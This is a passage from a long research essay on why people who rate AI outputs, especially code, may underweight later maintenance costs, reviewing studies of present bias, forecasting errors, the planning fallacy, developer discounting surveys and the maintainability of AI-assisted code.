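The students were present-biased about both food and money, although they should have been biased only about food if borrowing and saving hide present bias in experiments with money. Cheung and colleagues suggest that students at top universities may have few problems with self-control, which would explain why they show so little bias. Some researchers have suspected that the timing of payment explains the weak bias instead, since experimenters often pay "immediate" sums hours after a session. *How Soon is Now?* describes an experiment with 494 people in Kenya in which some received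 same-day payments straight after the session and others at the close of business. Late payment cannot be the whole explanation, because the Berkeley participants received their cash immediately and still showed hardly any bias.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates from 28 articles. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, mainly according to whether the reward was money or something else. For money, the estimates also depended on how long people waited for the payment that was supposed to be immediate. Imai and colleagues found signs that researchers selectively report results that show present bias, though only to a modest degree. Correcting for this weakened the contrast between money and other rewards. Selective reporting may therefore explain part of the apparent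 difference between a β near 1 for money and a lower β for work.

That analysis includes only studies that use convex time budgets, which keeps the method constant. Cheung reports that hypothetical rewards made no difference to estimates of present bias in the meta-analysis Cheung, Tymula and Wang completed in 2023. Meta-analyses that select studies by different rules can easily produce different averages, since the method of measurement, the reward and the people studied all affect β.

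The last column of this table applies the rule that a present-biased person accepts a later cost of up to 1/β times the immediate benefit. The rule assumes that she foresees the cost correctly and will bear all of it.

| Experiment | What people chose | β | Largest later cost accepted for a $1,000 benefit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | Money, three-week waits | 0.988 | $1,012 |
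| Augenblick and colleagues | Greek letters and Tetris | 0.888 | $1,126 |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Transcription | 0.83 | $1,205 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Unhealthy food | 0.71 | $1,408 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Healthy food | 0.69 | $1,449 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.65 | $1,538 |

At the lowest of these values, the developer would still give her $1,000 repair 65% of its weight. Using the results of the experiments with work, which are closest to her situation, the figure would be between 83% and 89%.

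### Errors that look like impatience

Hyperbolic discounting may result less from impatience than from difficult arithmetic. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this in *Complexity and Time* by removing the delay from the standard questions. They gave 500 people choice lists about delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months, and a second set, which they call atemporal mirrors, in which the same $50 was "shrunk" twelve times by 4% and paid immediately.

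A mirror has a correct answer, and patience does not affect it because all the money arrives immediately. Shrinking $50 by 4% once leaves $48, doing so twelve times leaves $30.64, and doing so 84 times leaves $1.62. People responded too little to the number of steps, valuing the payments too low when there were few and too high when there were many, and their answers followed the familiar hyperbolic curve. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve extra steps, which is 86% as much.

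Fitting the β–δ formula to the mirror answers gave a β of 0.85. This can only reflect mistakes, although in most experiments it would pass for clear evidence of present bias. People who put a low value on a shrunk payment also tended to put a low value on the matching delayed payment. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34 after allowing for differences between the questions.

To test the same link in other ways, Enke and colleagues asked 645 people how sure they were of each answer and repeated some of the questions. Where people were fully certain and gave the same answer twice, the discount rate declined only about a tenth as much as it did for other answers. In a further test with 302 people, answers became more hyperbolic when the researchers wrote the sums or dates as algebraic expressions and set a 25-second time limit. The delayed payments in these tests were hypothetical,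 but the link with uncertainty and inconsistency also appeared among 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers with different dates.

The evidence that mistakes explain the shape of the curve is strong, but it does not rule out present bias. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that people became noticeably more patient when both payments were delayed by the same amount of time. This change was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers, and it did not appear in the mirrors. Comparing a choice that starts today with the same choice moved to a later date therefore seems to separate present bias from mistakes of this kind. The experiments with unpleasant work make that comparison, but Thaler's questions about $15 now do not, so part of the steep short-run discounting he found may be error.

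A rater who judges a complicated piece of code has a harder problem than any of these subjects had. She has to guess how likely a repair is, how large it would be and when it would come, then weigh all that against the benefit of having the code today. If she makes the same kind of error, a repair twice as large will lower her rating by much less than twice as much. She will also neglect the repair more for complicated code than for simple code, whatever the delay. But this kind of error should not make her reverse her choice when delivery moves from today to next month.

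### Noisy foresight

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson derive hyperbolic discounting differently, in a model that Enke and colleagues cite as a theoretical forerunner of their own work. The model describes a person who is perfectly patient but sees the future poorly. Her impressions of later outcomes are right on average but less reliable the further ahead she looks. Because she knows this, she sensibly combines each impression with what she expects of such outcomes in general.

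Suppose outcomes vary around zero with variance v, and the noise in her impression has variance sD, which grows in proportion to the delay D. The standard statistical rule for combining the two gives her impression a weight of v/(v + sD). Writing α for s/v turns this into

weight = 1/(1 + αD)

which is the hyperbolic discount formula with α in place of k. If α is 3 per year, her estimate of a $1,000 repair eight weeks away averages $684, exactly as if she were discounting hyperbolically, although she cares as much about the eighth week as about today.

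The result changes if the developer starts from an expectation other than zero. If she knows that repairs of this kind usually cost about $400, she would on average estimate the $1,000 repair at $810 and a $100 repair at $195. An impatient person gives every later cost less weight, but someone with noisy foresight underestimates unusually expensive repairs and overestimates cheap ones. Someone with noisy foresight should also improve with experience, because an engineer who has maintained similar code for years has a clearer impression of what will go wrong.

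Giving the rater reliable information would distinguish noisy foresight from smooth hyperbolic discounting. Once she knows that the repair will cost $1,000, a rater with noisy foresight should count the full sum because her estimate is no longer noisy, whereas an impatient rater would still discount it. Changing the delivery date would not distinguish the two explanations when the rater's starting expectation is zero, because both then predict the same weights at every date.

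### Judging for someone else

The participants in the experiments described so far were all choosing money, food or work for themselves, so the values in the table don't apply directly to a hired annotator. Her ratings depend instead on how well she understands the people who will use the output.

Participants in unpleasant-work experiments have also been asked to predict other people's choices. They allow for much of the present bias in others, even though they expect almost none in themselves. An annotator with this ability could pass on most of a user's bias when guessing which output the user would click on. If users have a β of 0.83 and she allows for three quarters of their bias, she would judge as if β were 0.87. She would then accept later drawbacks of up to 1.15 times the immediate benefit, while users would accept up to 1.20 times.

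Some instructions may also trigger a labeler's own present bias. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labelers, in borderline cases, which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. To answer, a labeler has to imagine that she is the one waiting for help. Imagining this could be enough to produce present bias, since hypothetical rewards produce about as much of it as real ones. She would have much less reason to imagine herself receiving the output if she were asked which one would leave the user better off in two months.

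### Checking is also unpleasant work

A rater's present bias can also make her check less carefully, since checking takes effort now and its benefits come later. *Procrastination and Impatience* describes a common view among economists that highly impatient people put off activities whose downsides come first and overindulge in those whose downsides come later. Approving code after a quick look fits both patterns.

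Augenblick and Rabin's participants, much like paid annotators, worked for money they would receive later, and they chose 10–12% less work for today than for other days. If checking follows the same pattern, a developer who would have planned 20 minutes of checking will do about 18. Losing two minutes might matter occasionally, but it could hardly account for evaluators who miss more than half of the critical errors in a summary.

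If checking is all or nothing, present bias could have a larger effect, but only on developers who are close to indifferent about checking. Suppose comparing the files side by side for duplicated parsing rules takes ten minutes, and finding them now would save the whole three-day repair, or 1,440 working minutes. A developer without present bias should check if she sees at least a 0.7% chance of finding the problem. With a β of 0.83, the threshold rises to 0.8%, so present bias changes her decision only if her estimate falls between the two. A developer who skips the comparison probably thinks the risk is negligible or expects somebody else to do the repair.

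Putting the check off can do more damage than deciding against it. Suppose the comparison still takes ten minutes, but each day of waiting wastes another minute because colleagues build on the duplicated code. Checking today takes ten minutes. Checking tomorrow brings the total to eleven, but at a β of 0.83 that feels like 9.1 today, so she waits. She expects to check tomorrow because she thinks her β is about 0.96, and at that value another day's delay would not seem worth it. But she makes the same choice each day, and after eight working weeks the delay has wasted 40 minutes and the ten-minute check is still not done.

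Someone who understood her own bias would know that tomorrow's choice will look like today's. She would put the check off for two days at most, because a three-day delay would feel like 10.8 minutes. Augenblick and Rabin's finding that people recognise so little of their present bias therefore matters more for postponed checks than for the rating itself.

A hired annotator usually has to rate one sample before moving on to the next, so she has less opportunity to procrastinate. If she earns a fixed amount per sample and nobody audits her work, even a perfectly patient annotator has no financial reason to spend ten extra minutes on a sample. β matters only when careful work affects her later pay.

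### From laboratory subjects to raters

Nobody appears to have estimated β for people who rate AI outputs. The nearest equivalent is probably copying Greek letters, which is also repetitive, paid screen work and was done largely online in the Berkeley experiment. An annotator's β could still differ from the 0.888 estimated at Berkeley, since estimates for money alone range from 0.65 among Chinese teenagers to 0.988 at Berkeley, and companies recruit annotators from many countries and income levels. Imai and colleagues found somewhat stronger present bias among university students than in the general population, but students mostly took part in laboratory studies and other people in field studies, so the setting may explain the difference.

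The laboratory delays were also short, usually one to six weeks. This hardly matters under the β–δ formula, but if discounting is smoothly hyperbolic, people would give a consequence six months away less weight than these experiments suggest.

A company could cheaply adapt the Berkeley design by asking its annotators to divide a batch of checking between next week and the week after, then asking them again when next week arrives. The difference between their answers would give a β for checking among the people whose ratings the company uses. A survey question would cost even less. According to Cheung, agreement with the statement "I live for today and do not think about tomorrow" predicts people's choices when the earlier payment is immediate, but not when both payments are in the future.

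Neither measurement would show how well annotators foresee a repair. The Berkeley researchers had participants do twenty tasks at every session so that the participants would know what they were postponing, but a rater who has just received a new module has had no such practice.

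## Predicting how a later cost will feel

A rater without that practice can only imagine how the repair will feel. Experiments on such affective forecasts have found several errors that have nothing to do with impatience. Some lead people to overestimate how bad a future unpleasant experience will feel, and others lead them to underestimate it.

One of these errors is especially easy to confuse with discounting. *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, lists "future anhedonia", the belief that feelings will be weaker in the future than they are now. A developer who believed this about a repair would give it less weight the later it came. She would care about her future feelings as much as her present ones but underestimate their strength.

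### Bad events that feel less bad than expected

The best-known error is the impact bias, the opposite tendency to overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect one's feelings. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues called it the durability bias in *Immune Neglect* (1998) and looked for it in six studies.

In one study, students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a breakup averaged 5.27, and they expected to average 3.89 two months after one. The 36 whose relationships had ended within the previous two months averaged 5.42, so they were about as happy as those who had never had a breakup. In another study, assistant professors expected to average 3.42 over the five years after being denied tenure. Former colleagues whom the university had denied tenure in the past five years reported an average of 4.71, but there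 were only seven of them.

People who dread a breakup may avoid relationships or cling to them, so the groups in these comparisons could differ from the start. Gilbert and colleagues therefore followed the same voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas, although they reached only 25 of the original 57 a month later. Supporters of the loser, Ann Richards, rated their happiness at 5.00 before the vote and expected it to be 4.07 a month after a defeat, but they then reported 5.33. They also thought better of the winner, George Bush, than they had predicted, even though he had not yet taken office.

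Forecasts of good events were much more accurate. The average effect size across these three studies was about 0.4 for bad events and at most 0.12 for good ones, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. A rater with this bias would give too much weight to a later cost she had in mind, and roughly the right weight to a later benefit.

The researchers argue that people rationalise their disappointments without noticing, and so don't allow for this when they predict how they will feel. They call this oversight immune neglect, comparing the rationalising to an immune system that works unnoticed. To test the idea, they had female students apply for a $25 job by answering questions into a microphone. Some believed that one business student would decide, based on answers that had little to do with the job. Others believed that three business students would decide, based on relevant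 answers, and would reject an applicant only if all three agreed. Everyone then received a rejection letter.

Thirty-nine of these students had forecast how they would feel ten minutes after a rejection. They expected to be about two points less happy on a ten-point scale, whether the procedure was fair or unfair. After ten minutes, those rejected under the unfair procedure were as happy as they had been at the start, while those rejected under the fair one were 1.26 points less happy. An unfair decision is easier to explain away, and the students had not allowed for this. The evidence comes from comparisons the researchers planned in advance. The broader test of whether forecasts and experiences responded differently to fairness over time was not statistically significant.

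A second cause is focalism, which means thinking too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win and forget about deadlines, car repairs and visiting friends. In an experiment with college fans, thinking about such things before making a forecast reduced the error but did not remove it.

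These findings are about feelings, so they are of limited use for ratings. A developer may recover from an irritating repair sooner than she expects, but the repair still takes three days, and her employer still pays for them. A developer who is stuck with a module may also rationalise and come to think better of it, as Richards's supporters did of Bush, and her hindsight rating would then understate the trouble it caused.

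### What people think the question asks

Some of the impact bias may come from how researchers measure it. In a typical experiment, people imagine a particular event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they report how happy they are in general, without any mention of the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the event. If so, the prediction and the later report are about different feelings.

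This differs from focalism, in which people understand the question but answer it wrongly. To separate the two, Levine and colleagues questioned students three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election and again one to three days after it. They analysed the 394 students who had a clear preference. Before the vote, they asked half of them how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and the other half how happy they would feel about his victory. After the vote, they split each group again, asking half the general question and half the specific one.

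Students accurately predicted their feelings about the result. They overestimated only when both the prediction and the report were about happiness in general. The same thing happened with exam grades. Most participants misread the general question in the way the researchers suspected, and clearer wording significantly reduced the overestimate.

Levine and colleagues also combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis, which has been the focus of most of the argument since. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that it left out many studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified or miscoded others, and merged conditions designed to produce opposite effects. For studies that asked about a specific event straight after it happened, Levine and colleagues put the average overestimate at −0.01 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. Wilson and Gilbert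 put it at 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies. Only seven studies fell into this category, and the two sides coded four of them very differently.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered partly with a new experiment. Gilbert's team had once asked people to predict how bad they would feel after reading a newspaper story about a child's death. People who read the whole story felt less bad than that, but they had answered some questions about the writing before they reported their feelings. Levine's team ran a similar study and varied what happened between the story and the report:

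| Group | Bad feeling, on a 9-point scale |
|---|---|
| Predicted from a summary | 4.92 |
| Read the story, reported at once | 4.33 |
| Read the story, answered questions about the writing first | 3.41 |
| Read the story, watched a neutral two-minute video first | 2.93 |

The original overestimate appeared again in the last two groups. In the group that reported at once, feelings did not differ significantly from the forecast. Wilson and Gilbert say it makes no sense to call a report after two minutes "delayed", since people must still be thinking about the story. The new figures are evidence against this, because a good part of the feeling had faded after two minutes.

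Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their lives in general, but they dispute that people also misjudge how they will feel while the event is on their minds. A developer repairing code thinks about the repair all day. On their account, she could predict fairly well how she will feel during those three days, and would misjudge mainly the weeks afterwards. The impact bias would then add little to the weight she gives the repair.

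### Assuming that the present state will last

Tired participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment wanted less work on later dates too, as if their tiredness would last. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give a formula for this projection bias:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is how much a person will like outcome c in the state s she is in when it arrives, and u(c, s′) is how much she would like it in her present state, s′. If α is 0, she predicts her future feelings correctly. If α is 1, she assumes she will feel the same then as she does now. If α is between 0 and 1, she knows which way her feelings will change but underestimates by how much.

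The Amsterdam snack experiment can be used to estimate α. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, approached 200 employees either late in the afternoon, when most were hungry, or just after lunch. They asked each one to choose a snack to be eaten at one of those two times the following week. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

| State when choosing | To eat when hungry | To eat after lunch |
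|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 44% |
| Just had lunch | 56% | 26% |

If people whose present and future states matched (the 78% and the 26%) chose according to their real tastes, then people who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon should have reached 78%. They reached 56%, which is 30 of the 52 points between the two figures, so α is about 0.42. Hungry people choosing for after lunch covered 34 of the 52 points, so their α is 0.35, or 0.31 with the 42% that Loewenstein and colleagues give for that group. These values are rough because the formula describes how much one person likes something, while the percentages describe how many people chose it.

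The same employees showed both projection bias and present bias, which the experiment separates by using different comparisons. Of those who chose a snack just after lunch, to eat just after lunch on a later day, 62% of the ones who had picked fruit switched to something unhealthy when the snacks arrived. They were as hungry when they planned as when they ate, so they had no change in hunger to mispredict. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to the pull of the immediate reward.

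Projection bias can also make the future look worse than it turns out to be. Loewenstein and colleagues use it to explain why healthy people rate life on chronic dialysis at 0.39, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health, while patients rate it at 0.56. In their account, healthy people underestimate how far they would adapt. This looks much like the impact bias. Focalism could also explain the gap, but when researchers tried to widen healthy people's focus, their estimates moved further from the patients'. Noise may be an exception to the pattern of underestimating adaptation, since people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated.

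When someone makes a single decision, projection bias is as likely to make them reject a good purchase as accept a bad one. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people buy too much on average when they can buy on any of several days and can't easily undo the purchase. They may turn an item down on days when it looks poor, but they still buy it on a day when it looks good. Accepting code works the same way. A suggestion can wait in a review queue until a day when its faults seem minor, and it is much harder to remove than to accept once colleagues have built on it.

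### Underestimating the work

A rater also has to predict how much work the repair will take. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own task will go to plan, even though one knows that similar tasks have usually run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses and asked when they would submit. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages exclude four students who had not finished two semesters later. Only 30% submitted by the date they had predicted. The researchers also asked for a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half the students met even that date.

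The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77. In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting. The students mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned how long earlier work had taken. They also blamed past delays on outside events that were unlikely to recur. When the researchers told them to connect their past experience with the present task, the bias disappeared.

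Writing a thesis is very different from repairing code, but Buehler and colleagues also cite a study in which professional engineers consistently predicted that overhauls of power-station equipment would finish earlier than they did. *Backward planning*, a later paper on planning from the deadline back to the start, refers to similar results for many personal, academic and work tasks.

If a developer underestimated a three-day repair by the same proportion as the thesis students, she would expect it to take 1.8 days. Her rating would reflect 61% of the work, which would look like a β of 0.61 in the ratings data, lower than any of the laboratory estimates for work. However, the students predicted a date, not a number of hours. Some of their theses were probably late because other things took up their time, and such delays would not add to the labour of a repair.

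The planning fallacy seems to apply only to one's own work. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long someone else would take, the observers overestimated, and they relied more on that person's past record than people predicting their own times did. A hired annotator might therefore overestimate the work a developer's repair will take, while the developer underestimates it.

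### Accepting code on a quiet morning

Suppose the import module arrives on a quiet morning. The developer is rested, has no deadline, and this time notices the four copies of the parsing rules. She accepts the code anyway because she doesn't expect merging them later to be much trouble. The repair will take three days and fall just before a release. An hour of this work feels 1.5 times as bad then as it would on a quiet day, so the repair will feel as bad as 4.5 quiet days of the same work.

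If she underestimates the work by as much as the thesis students did, she expects it to take 1.8 days. If her α is 0.4, close to what the snack choices imply, she expects each hour to feel 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3 times as bad as on a quiet day. Multiplying the two gives the equivalent of 2.4 quiet days, or 53% of the real figure.

The result depends on her state at both times:

| When she rates | When the repair comes | Weight if she estimates the work correctly | Weight if she expects 61% of the work |
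|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Hurried | 87% | 53% |
| Rested | Rested | 100% | 61% |
| Hurried | Hurried | 100% | 61% |
| Hurried | Rested | 120% | 73% |

The 1.5 is invented, and the other two numbers come from studies of snacks and theses, so only the pattern deserves much attention. With these values, misjudging the amount of work matters more than misjudging the mood. A hurried rater who estimates the work correctly gives the repair too much weight if she will be rested by then. Present bias would reduce every figure further. For example, a β of 0.83 would lower the 53% to 44%.

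The impact bias could offset some of this. To cancel the errors in the first row, it would have to make the repair seem almost twice as bad as it will feel.

### Which errors are likely to affect ratings

Participants in these experiments predicted how they would react to breakups, elections, sad stories and snacks, or when they would finish their theses. None of them was judging AI outputs, so we can only infer that the results apply to raters, and the inference is better supported for some errors than for others.

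The planning fallacy probably carries over best to developers who will do the repair themselves, since it appears in ordinary work and persists even in people with plenty of experience. Projection bias is also a good candidate, because Augenblick and Rabin found it in paid screen work, although the effect was small. A company could test for projection bias with the Amsterdam design by having developers rate the same code in a calm week and in a hectic one, with the delivery and repair dates held constant. Projection bias would make the repair count for less in the calm week, whereas a low β would produce no difference between the two ratings.

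The impact bias is the least likely to apply here. Gilbert and colleagues think that people start to rationalise only when something hurts enough, and the Happier Lives Institute's list includes the related finding that intense feelings tend to fade faster than mild ones. Duplicated parsing rules are a mild nuisance that comes back with every new file format. They may be more like noise than losing a job, in which case a developer wouldn't get over them faster than expected and might even underestimate how irritating they become.

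All of these errors also require the rater to think of the repair, and many raters will not. Suppose three developers in ten notice the duplicated rules, and each gives the repair 53% of its weight. The average weight across all ten is 16%. If the impact bias doubled the estimates of the three who noticed, the average would rise only to 32%, because the other seven made no forecast to inflate.

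## Software developers: surveys of discounting and the later cost of AI-written code

A developer with a quiet week can build another feature or do something that will make later work easier. In two surveys published in 2019, researchers gave people in software a version of this choice and asked for a numerical answer, to test how they weigh a later benefit described to them. More recent studies follow AI-written code after a team has accepted it, to test whether it creates any extra work later.

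### The smallest saving worth waiting for

*Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 33 developers at two large software companies in Greece. Each developer imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule. They could spend five days of the coming week either building a feature planned for the next iteration or adding a software library that would provide no new functions but had a 60% chance of saving work over the course of the project. The developers wrote down the smallest saving, in days, that would make them prefer the library.

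Participants answered first for a one-year project, which gave the researchers a baseline, and then for projects of one, two, three, four, five and ten years. Adding the library takes five days and has a 60% chance of saving time later, so the possible saving must be at least 8.3 days to recover those five days on average. Answers ranged from 1 to 80 days. The researchers suggest that people who asked for less than 8.3 days either liked the risk or had other reasons to want the library, such as the chance to try something new.

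To convert the answers into annual discount rates, the researchers used the exponential formula:

rate = ln(F/P) / t

P is the saving a person wants from the one-year project, F is the saving she wants from a longer one, and t is the number of extra years. Someone who wants to save 10 days on a one-year project and 20 on a two-year project has a discount rate of 69%.

In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (2019), Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues found that the median discount rate fell from about 70% for the two-year project to roughly 40% for the five-year one. The two companies' curves were almost identical, although one makes systems for banks and government and the other makes simulation software. The researchers later repeated the survey.

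Individual developers differed far more. One apparently wanted about 30 times the saving from a two-year project as from a one-year project. Three people at one of the companies asked for the same saving whatever the project's length, so they did not discount at all. Nearly everyone's rate was low by ten years, partly because the formula divides by the number of extra years. Asking for 30 times the saving implies an annual rate of 340% over one extra year but only 38% over nine.

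Taken at face value, a rate of 70% a year has little effect over the eight weeks before the import module needs repair. The $1,000 would still count as about $900, slightly more than the laboratory experiments with unpleasant work suggest.

### The replication and the meaning of 9

Fagerholm and colleagues put the same question to 129 people in 16 groups from six countries. Thirteen of the participants were students, and 44 of the others came from one Greek company. Answers this time ranged from 1 to 700 days. As before, the median discount rate was positive and fell as projects got longer.

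To compare people, the researchers gave each one a single score. They divided the person's baseline answer by their answer for each longer project, so wanting twice the baseline saving gives a value of 0.5. They then plotted these values from year 1 to year 10 and used the area under the curve as the score. A smaller area means more discounting.

The score had no detectable link with age, years of work, training or how flexibly the person's team planned its work. It varied with breadth of experience, which the researchers measured by counting how many of seven areas, such as architecture, testing and maintenance, a person had been responsible for. The median score was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for those with moderate experience and 9 for those with the broadest experience.

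A person who does not discount scores 9, because her value stays at 1 over the nine years of the plot, giving an area of 9 × 1. Anyone who asks for a smaller saving from a longer project scores above 9. The most broadly experienced group had a median of 9, so at least half of them showed no discounting on this measure.

The evidence for a link with experience is weaker than the gap between 2.46 and 9 suggests. The p-value was 0.02, but the researchers tested five background factors, and a standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01. Medians varied about as much between countries, from 2.43 in Germany to 9 in the United Kingdom, but the samples were too uneven to test that difference. If the British respondents also tended to have broader experience, it is impossible to tell from the survey whether country or experience mattered.

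### Discounting or a yearly target

The German median of 2.43 suggests that some respondents may have had no view about delay and simply expected a library to save a fixed number of days, such as ten, for every year of the project.

| Length of project | Saving she asks for | Annual discount rate this implies | Value relative to one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 days | – | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 20 days | 69% | 0.50 |
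| 3 years | 30 days | 55% | 0.33 |
| 4 years | 40 days | 46% | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 50 days | 40% | 0.20 |
| 10 years | 100 days | 26% | 0.10 |

Her score is 2.43, the same as the German median and almost the same as the median for people with narrow experience. It is also the score of the one respondent whose curve Fagerholm and colleagues print as an example. Her implied rates of 69% and 40% match the Greek medians for two and five years. Only the ratio between answers affects the rates, so a target of five or twenty days a year would give the same results. This could explain why two quite different companies produced the same curve.

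Her answers also fit the hyperbolic formula perfectly, with k at 1 per year, but a yearly target is a simpler explanation than discounting. If the savings arrive evenly, 10 days over one year and 20 days over two years both provide 10 days in the first year. Discounting could make them equally attractive only if the 10 days in the second year counted for nothing, which no ordinary discount curve would produce. One of the Greek developers described something close to a yearly target, writing that the library had to return the time spent on it and the time for the feature "at least over every year."

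Other patterns of answers could produce a score of 2.43. The rule probably did not hold in Greece for the longest project, because anyone who started at ten days would have had to ask for 100, and nobody there asked for more than 80.

Becker and colleagues also noticed that some participants seem to have taken the blank to mean the saving per year. A developer with a target of ten days a year would then have written "10" every time and scored 9. Two people who want the same thing from a library could therefore score like the least and the most broadly experienced groups because they read the question differently. Becker and colleagues conclude that true discounting may be stronger than their figures suggest, since the yearly answers are too low when treated as totals. But participants who multiplied a yearly target by the length of the project would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

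### Why the survey cannot show present bias

Even if every respondent read the question as intended, the answers would say nothing about β. Treat the saving as arriving when the project ends. A β–δ developer is then indifferent between the feature and the library when

value of the feature = 0.6 × β × δ × P

for the one-year project, and

value of the feature = 0.6 × β × δᴺ × F

for a project of N years. The feature is worth the same in both cases, so the two right-hand sides are equal and β cancels. The ratio F/P, from which the researchers calculate the discount rate, depends only on δ. Someone with strong present bias and someone with none would get the same rate.

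Present bias could still raise the baseline answer if the feature is an immediate benefit. A developer with a β of 0.83 would then need a saving of 10 days in the one-year project instead of 8.3. One of the Greek developers did ask for 10 days, but explained that he or she wanted the five days back plus one more as a gain, adjusted for the 60% chance (6/0.6 = 10). The feature is hardly an immediate benefit, however, because the team had scheduled it for the next iteration. Building it early mainly frees time later, and both options involve five days of work now.

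The researchers also varied the length of the project, not the date of the saving. A longer project postpones some of the saving but gives the library more time to be useful. Several developers reasoned this way, and one wrote that the risk was easier to take over a longer period, although the question fixed the chance of success at 60% for every length. The shortest comparison is between one year and two, while the duplicated parsing rules cause trouble after eight weeks. Any extra weight on the present would have had its full effect long before the first year ended.

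The survey does better at separating discounting from a failure to foresee the consequences, because respondents know what the library might do and how likely it is to work. But it doesn't specify who benefits, and a developer who expects to leave within three years has little personal reason to care about savings in year eight. Fagerholm and colleagues mention staff turnover, job rotation and how companies reward people among the circumstances that could make discounting reasonable. They claim only that people behave as if they discount.

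Researchers could measure β by adding the two-date comparison to this question, asking half the developers to plan for this week and the other half to plan for a week three months from now. The alternative to the library would also have to offer an immediate reward, such as a working feature the developer can demonstrate that afternoon.

These two surveys seem to be the only measurements of developers' time preferences so far, although a later one could easily have been missed. Both predate today's AI coding assistants, and neither involved judging someone else's code.

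### When another developer has to change the code

Reviewers in open-source projects judge code much as raters judge an assistant's output. A contributor submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and a project member decides whether to merge it. Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests written with Anthropic's Claude Code and found that projects merged 83.8% of them. Whether the reviewers neglected anything depends on how much maintenance the code needed later.

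*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment on this question. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. They submitted 37 working solutions written without AI and 39 written with AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. In the second phase, 75 other people each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without using AI. Nearly all the participants were professional developers.

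Participants who used AI in the first phase finished about 31% faster at the median. In the second phase, people took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes to extend code written without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either. The study therefore found no evidence that the time saved in the first phase led to extra work in the second.

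The experiment could have missed a moderate slowdown. An extra 38 minutes would make the second task about 22% longer. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but had only 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the completion times are their own estimates.

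Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code made some of them give up, the results leave out the code that was hardest to extend. Some evidence suggests otherwise, since the 24 first-phase solutions that nobody managed to extend scored about the same as the rest on an automatic measure of code quality. People also chose, at least in part, whether to work with AI in the first phase, and those who did included more Java beginners. A second analysis that adjusted for this was also inconclusive.

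Nobody reviewed the first-phase code before handing it on, so the experiment does not test whether a reviewer would have foreseen how hard it would be to change. The result still matters for interpreting ratings. If AI-assisted code takes no longer to change than other code, a reviewer is right to add no penalty for later work, but her rating would look the same as that of someone who discounts later work heavily.

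The experiment also covers only one change to a small application. The duplicated parsing rules would make a little more work for the team with every new file format. Four of the AI users each added over 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four submitted 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a styling library, and received the second-highest quality score in the first phase. Borg and colleagues point out that even clean code takes more effort to maintain when there is more of it.

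### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

That problem appears in real projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects whose developers had added configuration files for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It compared monthly changes in these projects with those in 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. The method assumes that both groups would have developed in the same way without Cursor, and the months before adoption showed no evidence against this.

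Projects added several times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Other changes lasted:

| Outcome after adopting Cursor | Average change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +2.6% | No |
| Warnings from a code-checking program | +30.3% | Yes |
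| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Proportion of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

The discussion section of the paper gives 25% for complexity, but 41.6% is the figure in the results.

The duplication result is only weakly reassuring about the import module. The program usually counts a block as duplicated only if at least ten statements in a row, or 100 code symbols, are the same, so it could easily miss four slightly different copies of the parsing rules. He and colleagues also saw signs of a modest increase in duplication among the heaviest users.

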